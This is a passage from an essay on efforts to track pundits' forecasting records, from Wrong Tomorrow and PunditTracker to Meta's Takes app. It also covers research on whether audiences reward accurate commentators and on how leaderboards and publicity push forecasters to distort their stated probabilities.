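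The site accepted predictions up to five years ahead, so someone would have had to check outcomes until at least 2014. It has since closed. Upkeep may have been the reason, since Cegłowski ran it himself, but that is a guess.

### What one careful count found

In 2011 students at Hamilton College in New York State published a single, more systematic count. They started with 22 widely syndicated newspaper columnists and 36 people who had appeared more than five times on the three big Sunday television talk shows between September 2007 and December 2008. They drew 25 names at random and added the columnist George Will because he was prominent. They searched a random sample of each person's columns and transcripts for predictive words, which they rated from 1 ("will not happen") to 5 ("will absolutely happen"). This gave them 472 predictions to check against events.

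By a statistically significant margin, six of the 26 people did better than a coin flip and four did worse. The other 16 were not clearly different from a coin flip. If everyone had been guessing, only about one of the 26 would have stood out by chance, so there were real differences between them.

The 16 may still include some good forecasters, because the students had only about 18 predictions per person. A person has to get at least 14 of 18 right to beat a coin flip at the usual level of significance, and somebody who is right 65% of the time in the long run would do that only about one time in five. Several more years of predictions could have separated such people from the guessers. A coin flip is also the wrong standard for some predictions, since some events are much more likely than others.

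The students also looked for what accurate people had in common. Predictions that depended on a condition ("if he loses Ohio, he will drop out") came true less often, and people with law degrees did worse than people without. Liberals did better than conservatives, even after the students excluded predictions about the presidential and congressional elections. They warned that Barack Obama's victory might have favoured liberals and that another election season could turn out differently. Together, these factors explained only about 16% of the variation in accuracy, so readers who knew a pundit's politics and education would still have needed their past results to judge their accuracy.

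### A grade for Jim Cramer

Sanjay Ayer founded PunditTracker to keep that kind of record continuously. According to the site's mission statement, reprinted in The Reformed Broker's *Grading the Pundits’ 2012 Predictions* (2012), the media's lack of memory let pundits make extreme predictions at no risk. Ayer explained in an interview for On the Media's *Pundit Tracker* (2012) that when something dramatic happens, journalists search the archives for whoever predicted it. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, there is no news and nobody searches, so the public hears about the hits and not the misses. He had just watched a financial programme introduce a guest with a terrible overall record as an expert by citing the guest's only two correct forecasts.

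PunditTracker gave more credit for bold predictions than for safe ones, excluded predictions that were too vague, and planned to give partial credit to pundits who hedged. Its early studies found that football pundits at ESPN, Yahoo! and CBS made mediocre picks, and that the websites' own users generally did better. But the experts whom the financial magazine Barron's invites each year to pick stocks had quite a good record.

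Cramer was the first pundit to get a detailed grade. According to Columbia Journalism Review, PunditTracker checked 552 of his stock picks from 2011 and 2012, assuming that investors held each for three months. Only 46% beat the S&P 500. The picks lost 0.08% on average while the index gained 1.35%, so PunditTracker gave him an F. CXO had graded his forecasts of the whole market and found that 47% were right. Journalists reported both results, but Cramer was still on television more than a decade later. PunditTracker had promised to update his grade every quarter but has since closed.

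PunditFact rates pundits' statements about facts rather than their forecasts. The Tampa Bay Times and the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, created it in November 2013 to check what pundits say on television, in print and online. Three editors rate each claim on a scale called the Truth-O-Meter, and readers can see all the ratings for one person or television network (Sharockman, 2013, *Welcome to PunditFact*). Editors can check a factual claim within days, but a forecast may take years to settle, by which time the pundit and the editor may both have left their jobs. PolitiFact, the fact-checking website that hosts PunditFact, was still publishing ratings in August 2026. PolitiFact and CXO both belong to organisations that would exist without their scorecards, which may be one reason they lasted when Wrong Tomorrow and PunditTracker did not.

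### Facebook's two attempts

Facebook was better placed than any of these projects to find out whether ordinary users would make forecasts. Its experimental products group, which worked in teams of three to seven people, launched the Forecast app in June 2020. Users spent virtual points on the outcomes they thought likely, as in a prediction market, and a leaderboard ranked them by profit. Anyone could propose a question, though staff edited it first. Users could also earn points when others endorsed their explanation of a forecast.

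Rebecca Kossnick, who led Facebook's Forecast app, described the team's aims to LessWrong readers in *Launching Forecast, a community for crowdsourced predictions from Facebook* (2020). She cared more about better conversation than accuracy, and guessed that the app was less accurate than other forecasting sites as a result. But she also suggested that its points might one day serve as "a new form of expert credentialing", so that someone who consistently made good forecasts about the economy might get wider distribution for posts on the subject. Althaus and Kokotajlo proposed something very similar the same year, but Kossnick worked for the company that controlled the feed.

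By October 2020 users had made more than 50,000 forecasts on a few hundred questions, which Sempere said was perhaps 30 times Sempere's own total. Kossnick reported a Brier score of 0.204, measured halfway through each question's life, and compared it with a published figure of 0.227 for prediction markets. Sempere objected that because Forecast was so new, its questions probably closed sooner and so would be easier. Kossnick accepted this and added a note that the two numbers weren't really comparable. The figures show that users did better than random guessing, but not that the app rivalled specialised forecasting sites.

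The leaderboard was also a poor guide to forecasters' skill. One regular user was sometimes in the top ten, sometimes in the middle hundreds and sometimes unranked, despite steadily rising profits. Kossnick explained that the app valued each person's holdings at what they would sell for at that moment. A large bet pushes the price up, and selling it would push the price back down, so people who had bet heavily got no credit until the question closed. The team was already working on a fix, and was also trying to deal with the 1,000 free points users received every day, which were inflating everyone's totals.

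Facebook closed Forecast on 15 October 2021. According to Quartz's *Facebook is shutting down its experimental app Forecast*, many reviewers had been unsure whether they were meant to predict events or discuss them. The app ran only on Apple's phones, and several people who were active on other forecasting sites said they had never tried it for that reason. Kossnick had left for a startup in March, and the app's Twitter account had been inactive since January. Social Media Today lists Forecast among several apps from the same group that did not survive, including one for live audio chats and one for meeting celebrities. Since these other apps failed too, Forecast's closure is only weak evidence against forecasting in particular.

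Meta, as the company is now called, gives a more specific reason in documents quoted by Allyn (2026) in *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show*. It blames "the operational cost of manual question curation". The documents come from a team that wanted to rebuild the app with AI, and such a team would naturally blame something AI can fix. If the explanation is right, the main obstacle has gone, because AI can now write the questions. But the documents don't explain why an app with one of the largest potential audiences in the world had attracted so few forecasts.

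The rebuilt app is called Takes. According to the documents, from the first half of 2026, Meta's language model would write questions about trending topics, recommend markets to each user, and decide the outcomes in "near real-time". TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* (2026) reported on 16 November that staff had started using it. They stake points called "cred", short for credibility, and gain or lose them depending on whether they are right. The questions included whether Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, would become chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and who would win that Friday's *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz. Only employees could use the app at that point, and Meta had not decided whether to release it.

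Cred is the closest thing yet to a mass-market reputation for forecasting, but its meaning will depend on details that Meta hasn't announced. Points that measure winnings don't measure accuracy, since a user can collect more of them just by betting more often. In June Meta planned to give users a daily allowance of play money, as Forecast did, which would reward people for turning up. Because questions come from trending topics, cred would reflect knowledge of quiz shows as much as of public affairs. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta begins internal tests of prediction markets app*, relays a New York Times report that Meta hopes to benefit from the appeal of live betting without attracting regulators. If that is the main purpose, Meta may have little interest in identifying trustworthy commentators.

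Other sites have brought forecasting closer to existing discussions. Reddit let forum moderators run prediction tournaments in which members staked tokens with no cash value, so volunteers wrote and settled the questions. Metaculus made pages that linked public figures' statements to questions already on the site, so a pundit could appear there without signing up.

### Why pundits stay out

Hardly any well-known commentators have joined a tracker voluntarily. CXO says a few people proposed themselves for Guru Grades, but most lacked a reliable archive or had too short a record.

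The most likely explanation is that scoring can do no more than embarrass people whose standing doesn't depend on accuracy. Bob Garfield, who interviewed Ayer, said that television pundits are there to provide drama and that viewers want someone to confirm their views or start a fight. He doubted that CNN or Fox News cared whether their pundits were right.

Even good pundits might decline to have their forecasts scored. Suppose five pundits would earn average Brier scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 on the same questions, where lower is better. Their audiences take confident people at their word and expect a score of about 0.05. Even the best of the five would look worse after being scored, so none of them agrees to it.

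If platforms score people by default, a pundit who opts out has a visible blank beside their name. Suppose audiences assume that anyone with a blank has the average score of the unscored pundits. The average of all five is 0.20, so the pundits with 0.10 and 0.15 gain by being scored. The remaining three average 0.25, so the one with 0.20 joins too. The last two average 0.275, so the one with 0.25 also joins, and only the worst pundit has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. It is the strongest reply to the worry that pundits will refuse to be scored, and Raemon and Works in Progress are hoping for it when they suggest that people who avoid being scored would start to look suspicious.

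The process works only if audiences notice the blank and think less of the person for it, and they may do neither if they never wanted accuracy. It also requires pundits to make forecasts that someone can score. One reader of Yudkowsky's post predicted that if people began to pay attention to a tracker, pundits would take more care to be untestable. Another replied that pundits already did this. CXO excluded vague forecasts, so these couldn't lower a commentator's score. A tracker could partly address this by publishing the share of each person's forecasts that it couldn't grade.

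Comparing pundits fairly may also discourage them from publishing forecasts. *Improvement for pundit prediction comparisons*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the yearly predictions that several pundits were publishing and suggested that they all answer the same questions so that readers could compare their scores. A commenter replied that this would probably deter other pundits from starting. The author accepted that this might be a fatal flaw, because attracting more pundits mattered more than ranking the existing ones precisely.

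People who publish their forecasting records tend to have good ones. Cold Takes' *Track records for those who have made lots of predictions* rates three people as good: Alexander, the writer Gwern, and Peter Hurford, who posted forecasts on Twitter. None of them makes a living by arguing on television, and their readers care about calibration. Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, has the worst record on the list, and he did not compile it himself. He had become known for confidently predicting that Donald Trump would win in 2016. In June 2020 he gave Trump a 100% chance of winning again unless something big changed, and two days after the election he still thought Trump was the favourite.

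The list is small and informal, but it suggests that a voluntary scheme would mostly certify people who already have careful readers. A record of someone like Adams exists only if a stranger compiles it.

### Which obstacles have gone

| Attempt | Run by | Size | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru Grades, 2005–2012 | CXO Advisory | 68 commentators, 6,582 forecasts | Stopped after 2012, then resumed with forecasts from 2022 |
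| Punditwatch, 2008 | Hubdub | A short list of popular pundits | Closed within a year |
| Wrong Tomorrow, 2009 | Maciej Cegłowski | Predictions that users submitted | Closed |
| PunditTracker, 2012 | Sanjay Ayer | 552 stock picks by Cramer alone | Closed |
| Forecast, 2020 | Facebook | More than 50,000 forecasts in about four months | Closed in October 2021 |
| Predictionary, 2026 | One programmer | Eight followers on Product Hunt | Launched |
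| Takes, 2026 | Meta | Employees only | Still in testing in mid-November |

Software has made it much cheaper to keep a record of forecasts, and one person can now do work that seemed to need a large paid staff in 2009. CXO now uses Anthropic's Claude to rate how bullish each commentator's latest prediction is. Sheydin's *FactTracker* describes a tool that uses Google's Gemini to pull predictions out of text and checks them when their deadlines pass. One person built Predictionary, a public ledger with pages for figures such as Elon Musk and an AI forecast to compare with each new prediction. Software still makes mistakes, as World Monitor found when it audited its own scorecard.

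*Predictionary* is cheap to maintain, but that hasn't brought it an audience. Its page on Product Hunt, where its maker announced it, had eight followers. That isn't a count of users, but it is a modest start for a site that its maker says becomes valuable only "if enough people use it". A reader of Althaus and Kokotajlo's proposal gave a likely explanation for Forecast's lack of an audience, which was that people care far more about their Twitter follower counts than about points on a new app.

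By CXO's rule of thumb, a new tracker needs about two years before its grade on a market commentator means much, and software can't shorten that wait. People who forecast elections or wars give the tracker fewer chances to check them. Somebody has to keep the site running while it has little to show. PunditTracker and Wrong Tomorrow both promised future grades that would have been the most useful part of the record.

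Pundits have the same reasons to stay out of public scoring as they had in 2009, and only a platform that scores people by default could change those reasons. Meta says more than 3 billion people use at least one of its apps every day, so it could show scores beside names those people already see. So far it has kept both of its forecasting apps separate from Facebook and Instagram, where the pundits' followers are.

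## Whether audiences reward accuracy

Showing scores beside names would change who gets heard only if readers prefer people with good scores. Nobody has tested this with forecasts on a large platform. Most of the evidence comes from places where audiences chose whom to follow without seeing scores, and they did not choose the most accurate people.

### Popularity without scores

For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions about politics and the economy from 284 experts over twenty years. The better-known experts were more confident than the others but no more accurate. However, journalists and producers help decide who becomes well known, so the result may reflect their tastes more than the public's.

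Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, used Twitter because its users choose whom to follow. Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, they collected every tweet that named a team or its city, more than a billion, and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They judged confidence by the verb, so a user who wrote that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, but a user who wrote "beat" did not. Self-described sports experts counted as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts and as amateurs if it had not.

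Smith and Wooten then estimated how follower counts varied with accuracy and confidence, controlling for each account's age and how often it tweeted. Among professionals, calling every game correctly was associated with about 3.5% more followers, and constant confidence with almost 17% more. Among amateurs, the figures were 7% and almost 20%. Because amateurs don't have to please a television network, Smith and Wooten conclude that the public itself wants confident pundits.

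These figures probably understate the reward for accuracy. Mike Greenberg, an ESPN host with one of the verified accounts, made only 13 predictions and got two right. If pundits' long-run accuracy typically varies by about five percentage points and each makes 13 predictions, luck accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the variation in their recorded accuracy, and the estimated reward for accuracy will be too small by about the same proportion. Confidence is easier to measure from a few tweets, because a habit of writing "destroy" shows up quickly. Most of the followers had also presumably arrived before the playoffs, so they can't have been responding to these predictions.

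Investors lose money by following someone who is usually wrong, while sports fans lose little, so one might expect accuracy to matter more to investors. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*, studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 accounts on StockTwits, a social platform for investors. Software had rated each post as positive, negative or neutral about a stock. For each positive or negative post, they compared the stock's return over the next 20 trading days with the return its risk would predict, and counted a fall after a negative post as a success. The average account lost 0.67% a month by this measure.

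A single account's average is too noisy to take at face value, since the typical standard error was several percentage points. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore treated each one as a sum:

measured return = skill + luck

They assumed that luck follows a bell curve, whose width they could estimate for each account. They then looked for the mix of accounts with positive, zero and negative skill that best fit all the measured returns. In the best fit, 28% of accounts were skilled, and their advice beat the market by up to 2.6% a month, while 17% had no skill. The other 55% were "antiskilled", meaning their advice was reliably bad and lost 2.3% a month. LeCompte, in *Stocktwits Tweeters as Investing Experts*, summarises an earlier version that put the antiskilled group at 56%, and dates the posts to between July 2013 and January 2017.

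Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers in February 2018, after the period they had graded, and found that skilled accounts had fewer than the others. Skilled accounts also posted less and tended to disagree with recent news and price moves. Antiskilled accounts were more optimistic and chased stocks that had already risen. Few accounts were influential. The median had 10 followers, though the largest had almost 490,000.

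Gaining followers may have made some of the popular StockTwits accounts worse. ExpertFile's *Chasing followers makes crypto traders perform worse on social investment sites* describes a study, done with a social trading platform, in which traders who gained many followers became overconfident, traded more aggressively and got worse results. The researchers expected losing followers to reverse the effect, but it made traders even more aggressive.

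### What followers could have known

Twitter showed no track record for baseball predictions, and Kakhbod and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that StockTwits users couldn't see the skill estimates. Users could see how often an account posted, its tone, and its followers and likes. Kakhbod and colleagues argue that these clues were enough to identify skilled accounts, and that users ignored them. That seems to expect too much of users, since by the paper's estimate an account that posted ten times as often as another was only about 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled.

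Even a published record would have been a weak guide to most accounts. Suppose an account's advice had beaten the market by 3% a month, an exceptional result, with a standard error of 2.86 points, the median on the site. If the model's estimates are right, there is only about a 43% chance that the account was skilled, and a 37% chance that it was antiskilled and got lucky. Kakhbod and colleagues could identify fewer than 3% of accounts as unambiguously skilled.

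They do report that skill persisted, because accounts' first-year ratings overlapped with their ratings for the whole period. The whole period includes the first year, though, which weakens this evidence. They also simulated what StockTwits could do about its bad advisers. In their model, actively tracking quality sends new followers towards better accounts, and more transparency helps to even out growth between good and bad ones. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026) repeats the call for such measures. But the simulation can't show whether real users would respond to a rating, because the researchers had to assume how users respond.

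### Confident advisers in the laboratory

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how people judge witnesses after learning of their mistakes. According to the British Psychological Society, people given testimony about a car accident at first believed a confident witness more than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible. In later experiments with two opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People trusted witnesses who were confident when they had reason to be and not otherwise.

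This contradicts the "confidence heuristic", the idea that people simply take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tried to explain why some experiments supported the heuristic and others didn't. They asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with prizes for accuracy. Each person had one fictional adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right about each of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them by at least 20 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each guess.

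Afterwards, participants rated their advisers from 1 to 5. Advisers who had been right scored 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were modest. Those who had been wrong scored 2.23 if they were confident and 2.84 if they were modest. So confidence raised the ratings of accurate advisers a little and lowered those of inaccurate advisers more. How far people moved their own guesses towards the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence made no significant difference. But people whose adviser had been wrong every time still moved about half of the way, perhaps because they knew that the adviser had seen a full-body photograph.

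In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easy it was to learn whether the adviser had been right. Some people learned this for free, some could pay one lottery ticket per photograph to find out, and some could not find out at all. The table shows how far people moved towards the advice on average, where 100% means they adopted it completely.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Modest adviser |
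|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference not significant) |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

Only 44% of people ever bought the information when it was for sale. It cost one ticket, which was half the most that anybody could win on a photograph, so declining was often sensible. More worryingly, only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought it, compared with 53% of those with a modest adviser. People who never bought it moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards modest ones. The adviser's confidence made no difference among people who did buy it, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

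A tracker on its own website resembles the information for sale in the experiment, since readers have to take time to look a pundit up, and they will be least inclined to do so for the pundits who sound most certain. A score beside the pundit's name is closer to the free information, which is a good argument for putting scores where people already read. But the experiment made the scores unusually easy to use, since an adviser who is right five times out of five is obviously better than one who is wrong five times out of five. Readers would have much less reason to switch from a pundit who is right 50% of the time to one who is right 55% of the time.

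Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence* describes another, less encouraging experiment by Moore. In each of eight rounds, volunteers who were guessing weights bought advice from one of four other volunteers, after seeing how confident each adviser was. Confidence did more than past accuracy to win their trust. Choosing among several advisers, as these volunteers did, is closer to what people do on social media than judging a single adviser.

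### Corrections and ratings on real platforms

Community Notes gives people on X free information that an account has just been wrong. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around 3,516 posts from 2024 that users had flagged as misleading. About three-quarters of the records were for posts on which X eventually showed a note, and the rest were for posts whose notes never got enough support to appear. The researchers compared accounts whose notes had appeared with those whose notes hadn't yet or never did, which let them separate the effect of the note from the effect of the post being widely seen.

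The notes had no detectable effect on follower growth. The average daily change was 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. The lower end would add up to a loss of about 2% of an account's followers over two weeks, so a small loss is possible. Large accounts lost about 0.5% when a note appeared three days after the post, but this didn't hold up in other versions of the analysis. Bobek and Pröllochs mention surveys in which people say they would unfollow those who spread misinformation, but the study's results suggest that few do.

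There are two likely reasons. Many people follow accounts whose politics they share, and one correction may not matter much to them. Many followers may also never have seen the note. Earlier research found that half of a post's views come within about 80 minutes, but the median note in this sample took 16 hours to appear. A score beside the name would solve the timing problem because it would already be there when the next post went up. The study also provides little evidence about long records of error, since the researchers excluded accounts with more than ten notes. They suggest that platforms try showing each user's history of being fact-checked, which would be close to a track record.

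Recommending better accounts directly has also worked badly. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) tested advertisements encouraging people who followed misinformation accounts to follow health experts instead. The researchers could measure the result for only one of the two recommended accounts, Those Nerdy Girls, because the other, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, declined to share its follower lists. A neutral message brought Those Nerdy Girls two new followers (0.03%), and a persuasive message brought one (0.01%). The people targeted had already chosen unreliable sources, so they may be harder to persuade than the average user.

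The best evidence on public track records comes from a trading platform in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, by Hull and Qi, uses about 5.7 million trades by 32,104 of the platform's users, from its launch in 2014 to March 2023. Everyone's trades are public, and the platform rates performance from 0 to 3. A rating of 0 means the user has made no money, 1 means a positive return, 2 means better than half of users after allowing for risk, and 3 means the top 10%.

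Users with better ratings had more followers. Among people who joined at about the same time, those with ratings of 1, 2 and 3 had 10%, 15.2% and 26.2% more followers than those with a rating of 0, who averaged 144. Those with a rating of 3 therefore had about 38 more. The pattern on StockTwits is the opposite, and visible ratings may be the reason. But the two sites differ in other ways. Hull and Qi's users show what they bought, which is harder to fake than enthusiasm, and anyone who watches those trades can notice a successful trader without looking at the rating. Hull and Qi also had only a snapshot of who followed whom, so they can't tell whether the rating or the followers came first.

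Each extra trade was also associated with 0.2% more followers, so about 130 extra trades went with the same increase as the top rating. Users had about a 5% chance of following any given influencer overall, but were 6.3 percentage points more likely to follow someone from their own country and another 2.1 points more likely if they shared a language. The 100 most-followed accounts had an average rating of only 0.94.

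The platform's choices had the largest effect. It automatically made new users follow a changing set of accounts, which raised the chance of following those accounts by 15.4 percentage points. Because the set depended on when a user joined, Hull and Qi could treat it as nearly random and measure the effect of following. Following an account roughly doubled the overlap between the follower's holdings and the account's, and nearly tripled the overlap in what they sold. The accounts a platform shows people therefore affect how they invest, which makes Sempere's small boost for accurate accounts look more promising than the tally alone does.

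### Rewarding posts that people trust

Platforms could also reward accuracy by changing the buttons under posts. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (Globig, Holtz and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments with 951 people on simulated platforms. In the first, 106 people reacted to 100 news posts from PolitiFact, half of them true, using any of four buttons: like, dislike, trust and distrust. They distinguished true posts from false ones better with trust and distrust. On average, they used these buttons 12.7 percentage points more often on the posts each one suited (true posts for trust, false posts for distrust) than on the other posts. The equivalent gap for like and dislike was 4.7 points. They also used trust and distrust more often overall.

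In the second experiment, 288 other people decided which of the same posts to share. Some then saw how many people had trusted or distrusted each post they shared, some saw likes or dislikes, and some saw nothing. They believed the reactions were live, but the researchers had taken them from the first experiment. People who saw trust or distrust shared true posts 18 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap was about 8.5 points both for people who saw likes or dislikes and for people who saw no reactions. A third experiment, with 391 people, showed both buttons of a pair at once and produced the same pattern. Sharing didn't fall, which matters to platforms that depend on activity.

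Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true posts from false ones, by 23 points in the groups that saw likes or dislikes but only 8 points in the groups that saw trust or distrust. The difference between these gaps was borderline significant (p = 0.055). It is a hopeful sign, because the people who were worst at this task may gain the most from a better reward.

The experiments tested what people share, not whom they follow, and used posts about past events. Readers would have to press "trust" on a forecast before anyone knew the answer, so the button would reward predictions that seem plausible at the time. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, for example, would have drawn much distrust in 1915. A platform would need to award the credit again once the outcome is known, when most of the audience has moved on.

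People may choose better sources if they get help with the subject itself. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), some participants could follow an AI bot as well as other people. Over three rounds, they followed people whose beliefs were closer to the truth than those followed by a control group, even with the bot excluded. The average distance from the truth was 1.55, against 2.02 in the control group. They may have been looking for people who agreed with the bot, which happened to be right, rather than for accurate people. A forecaster's score can't help readers in this way, because it shows who has been right before but doesn't explain the question at hand.

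### The missing experiment

Nobody has shown the same forecasters to two groups of readers, one with scores and one without, and compared whom each group chose to follow. A platform could do this fairly easily by showing a random half of its users the scores of accounts with enough settled forecasts to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. If readers reward accuracy when they can see it, accurate accounts should gain more followers among users who see the scores, and inaccurate accounts should gain fewer or lose some. Dividing readers instead of forecasters means that both groups see the same posts, so any difference must come from the scores.

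The experiment needs a large audience. Suppose that 1% of the people who visit an accurate forecaster's profile normally follow it, and that a good score raises the share to 1.1%. The platform would need about 163,000 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. X or Meta could easily collect that many, but most of the sites that have tracked pundits probably could not.

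The platform should also look separately at people who already agree with a pundit. If they keep following the pundit after seeing a bad score, as X users did after seeing corrections, the scores might mostly guide people with no strong views. The platform could also test different ways of presenting the score. Few readers know whether a Brier score of 0.18 is good, and the Nordic platform's ratings, which compare each user with the others, are much easier to understand. A third group of users could see no scores but have accurate accounts ranked slightly higher in their feeds. The Nordic platform's defaults strongly affected whom people followed, so this might well influence users more than showing them scores.

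## How competing for attention changes what forecasters say

If a platform ranked accurate accounts higher, people who wanted a bigger audience would start to forecast with the ranking in mind. Forecasters can expect their best average Brier score when they report the probabilities they believe, but those who want to be noticed or to finish first can often do better by reporting different ones. How far their forecasts depart from their beliefs, and in which direction, depends on how the platform distributes attention.

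### Sharing the credit for a correct call

Many professional economic forecasters also generate publicity for their employers. Laster, Bennett and Geoum point out in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that the business press celebrates the previous year's most accurate forecaster and rarely mentions the least accurate. When Lawrence Meyer was a nominee for the Federal Reserve Board in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the most accurate forecast in Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that collects dozens of forecasts.

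In their model, everyone who makes the correct forecast gets an equal share of a fixed amount of publicity. Suppose ten commentators all believe that outcome A has a 70% chance and outcome B has a 30% chance. If all ten say A, each can expect 7% of the attention. The first to switch to B can expect 30%, because nobody else would share the credit. Others will follow until seven people say A and three say B. Each of the ten then expects 10% of the attention (0.7 / 7 for those saying A and 0.3 / 3 for those saying B). Nobody gains by switching, since a fourth person saying B would expect only 7.5% and an eighth saying A only 8.75%.

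More generally, if there are N forecasters and publicity is all they want, the number who forecast an outcome x is

n(x) = N × (probability of x)

All ten commentators agree that the probability is 70%, but the public sees seven of them arguing with three. A reader who counts the predictions on each side gets the right probability. A reader who follows just one commentator hears a confident prediction, and there is a three in ten chance that the commentator thinks it unlikely. Laster and colleagues find the same contrast in their full model, where forecasters deliberately bias their individual forecasts but the average is unbiased if high and low outcomes are equally likely.

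Most employers also want accuracy, and forecasts move closer together as accuracy matters more. But only a strong penalty for error makes everyone give the same forecast. In the example, the first person to leave a unanimous group gains 23% of all the attention available, so the expected penalty would have to be larger than that to keep the group together.

The model predicts that forecasters with the most to gain from publicity will make the most unusual forecasts. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth, which 129 organisations gave to Blue Chip over twenty years. The table shows how far each group's forecasts typically were from the average.

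| Employer | Average distance from the consensus, in percentage points of growth |
|---|---|
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Others, such as government agencies and insurers | 0.45 |
| Econometric modelling firms | 0.43 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |

Industrial corporations use forecasts mainly for their own planning, while independent consultants need to be known to earn a living. The order matches the model's prediction, but the type of employer explains only 10% of the variation in these distances. The independents also had the largest errors, so some of them may simply have been worse forecasters.

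Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied economists' forecasts in The Wall Street Journal, which prints each economist's name and employer. Economists whose firms bore their own names strayed further from the average forecast than others, by 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points for interest rates. Bank economists stayed closer to it. However, the differences between industries were no longer statistically significant once Mitchell and Pearce controlled for each person's habits. Few of the economists changed industry, so it's hard to tell whether the need for publicity makes people bold or bold people start their own firms.

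The simplest remedy is to stop dividing a fixed amount of credit. If a tracker gives each person the score their own forecast earned, ten people who all say 70% lose nothing by agreeing. Althaus and Kokotajlo's reward for beating the community also gives forecasters no reason to abandon a correct consensus, since they can only expect to lose by doing so. A platform can also show readers the average forecast, which is hard to beat. Only one of the 38 firms with long enough records in the Blue Chip data beat the consensus over the whole period. Four had beaten it in the first ten years, but none of those four did so again in the next nine.

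### One winner

A leaderboard tempts forecasters to exaggerate more than shared publicity does, because it rewards being slightly ahead. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has an 80% chance. If both say so, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one says 81% instead, that forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

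The rival can reply with 82%, and so on until both claim certainty. Neither then has a reason to retreat, because anyone who returns to 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen. Each again has a 50% chance of winning, but the public can no longer tell that both thought the event might not happen. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) proved more generally, in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, that someone who cares about beating a rival as well as about their own score will typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

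Competition distorts forecasts of quantities in a slightly different way. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe three people competing to give the closest forecast of a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them instead says slightly less than 0.5, that person wins whenever the number is lower, which is almost half the time. A pundit who forecasts the stock market alongside many others has the same reason to differ slightly from the consensus.

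People do play this way in the contest that Kaggle, a data science competition website, runs each year on an American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues complain that such contests produce forecasts designed to win and waste effort that could have gone into forecasting.

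### Contests in which honesty pays

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best choice if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. In such a contest, a forecaster either wins or loses for each possible set of outcomes. There are infinitely many probabilities to choose from but only finitely many patterns of winning and losing, so some dishonest forecast must do just as well as an honest one.

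Their solution is to leave the winner partly to chance. Each forecaster gets a quality score R, which is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. With n forecasters, each person's chance of winning the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (own R − average R of the others)

The chances always add up to 100%. The idea of measuring people against the average of the others comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who used it to set payments. Because the formula rises in a straight line with a proper score, a person who wants the best chance of winning has to aim for the best expected score. Stating q while believing p lowers the chance of winning by

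(q − p)² / n

Suppose one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and a rival says 90%. In an ordinary contest, the first forecaster has a 20% chance of winning by honestly saying 80% and an 80% chance by saying 91%. In the lottery, the chance of winning is 50.5% for saying 80%, 49.9% for saying 91%, and 48.5% for saying 100%.

The lottery's weakness is that everyone's chances are nearly equal. Among 100 forecasters, even a perfect one has at most a 2% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues designed a second version, which holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If one of two people averages a Brier score of 0.15 and the other 0.25, the better one has a 55% chance of winning each lottery, and about an 84% chance of winning the prize after 100 questions or 98% after 400. This version guarantees honesty only if the questions are unrelated,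 and political questions often aren't, because a strong election for one party can settle dozens of them at once.

Organisers haven't adopted either version. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant contest that has used such a lottery, and think the randomness is an important reason. People running a forecasting website would find it hard to explain why the lottery had given the badge to the second-best forecaster.

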